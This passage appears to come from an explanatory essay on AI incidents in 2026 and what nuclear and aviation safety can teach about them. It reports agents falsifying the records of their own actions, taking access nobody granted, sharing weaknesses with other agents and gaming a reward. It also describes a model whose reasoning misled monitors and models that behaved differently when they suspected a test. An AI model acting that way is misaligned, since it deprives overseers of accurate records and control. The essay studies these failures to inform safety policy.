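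All the incidents of 2026 happened while people could still shut the systems down. OpenAI deactivated the model that did most of the damage, and the model could not prevent it. An optimist can also point out that dozens of failures were recoverable and none was final, which gives trial and error a good chance, but only if the lessons carry over to more capable systems. Anthropic's experience is discouraging because, although it had seen milder cases of misbehaviour, its tests before release had given no warning of any as severe as that of Mythos 5.

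Whether trial and error is enough for AI agents depends largely on whether their ability to resist correction develops gradually. METR found agents researching how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records it checked contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Such agents fall between systems that people can easily correct and systems that they cannot. If this ability keeps growing in small steps, engineers will have incidents to learn from, but if the first agent to hide its actions well hides them completely, nobody will know that there is a case to study.

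Some people doubt that an AI system could defeat all human control, and say it would need something like magic to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replies that sceptics once said "magic" about AI companies getting billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which the companies then got by ordinary means. This shows that people have underestimated AI before, but not how much power a cleverer system would have.

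The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly and will not trust a system with important work until it has proved reliable on less important work. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to restrictions based on speculative forecasts, and recommend familiar protections such as monitoring and limited permissions.

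The incidents support the argument about protections. Anthropic's tests had a connection that should have been closed, and OpenAI had useful monitors that it had not switched on. The incidents fit the argument about slow adoption less well. The agents at OpenAI took access that nobody had given them, and most of the damage came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks does not affect what happens during a developer's own tests.

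The same problem affects OpenAI's case for gradual deployment. In March 2025 the company described progress towards AI with human-level abilities as a series of steps, with each system providing lessons for the next. A company that releases models in stages learns about those models, but the break-in involved an unreleased one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected that the company's statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune (2025)).

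OpenAI still expects to learn from experience, but its position has since changed. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards fell behind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "is a good time to slow down". How long this restraint lasts will depend partly on what its competitors do.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

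The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argues in an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, that AI companies are hostages of one another, as nuclear utilities were after Three Mile Island. He thinks they should regulate themselves before they lose credibility or face legal consequences. Bhardwaj points out that an AI system has already hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid.

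The nuclear utilities' own safety body, INPO, had advantages that a similar body for AI companies would lack. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, and some of their rivals are abroad or give their models away. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining even INPO.

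In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about self-regulation. They identify four causes of drift towards disaster in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, poor communication within organisations, and weakening outside oversight. They find all four in AI companies. They want safety staff to have authority that commercial managers cannot override, fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models, and an independent investigator like America's National Transportation Safety Board.

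They chose three organisations that had disasters, so, as they acknowledge, their cases cannot show how often such drift leads to disaster. The break-in fits their point about communication better than the idea of normalised deviance, because the leaders who restarted the tests did not know the message board existed and so had not accepted it as normal.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and is changing faster. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals conceivable and show what will not work. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve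 American dominance. A similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason.

AI systems change much faster than reactors or airliners, which makes it harder to learn from their accidents. A Russian reactor can run for 50 years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and was testing its successor by September. If Downer is right that airliners became safe because manufacturers kept their designs stable, AI companies are giving up much of that benefit. Some knowledge does last. OpenAI cites a game-playing program from about a decade ago that circled collecting points instead of finishing a boat race, and its agents in July were also trying to get a high score. Engineers have understood this kind of fault for years but haven't found a reliable way to prevent it.

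A second difference is that AI agents can be copied. The world has about 430 power reactors, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. The agents in July were not independent, because those that found a weakness told the others. Copying can also help safety, because a company that corrects a model can replace every copy it runs, though not the copies other people have downloaded.

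Unlike a valve or an O-ring, an AI system may respond to being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the experiment cannot show what they would do if they believed the harm was real. Anthropic also cannot simply rely on other AI systems to judge such behavior. When it ran some of its new monitors on the record of the original incident, they missed it because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded them that it was only a simulation.
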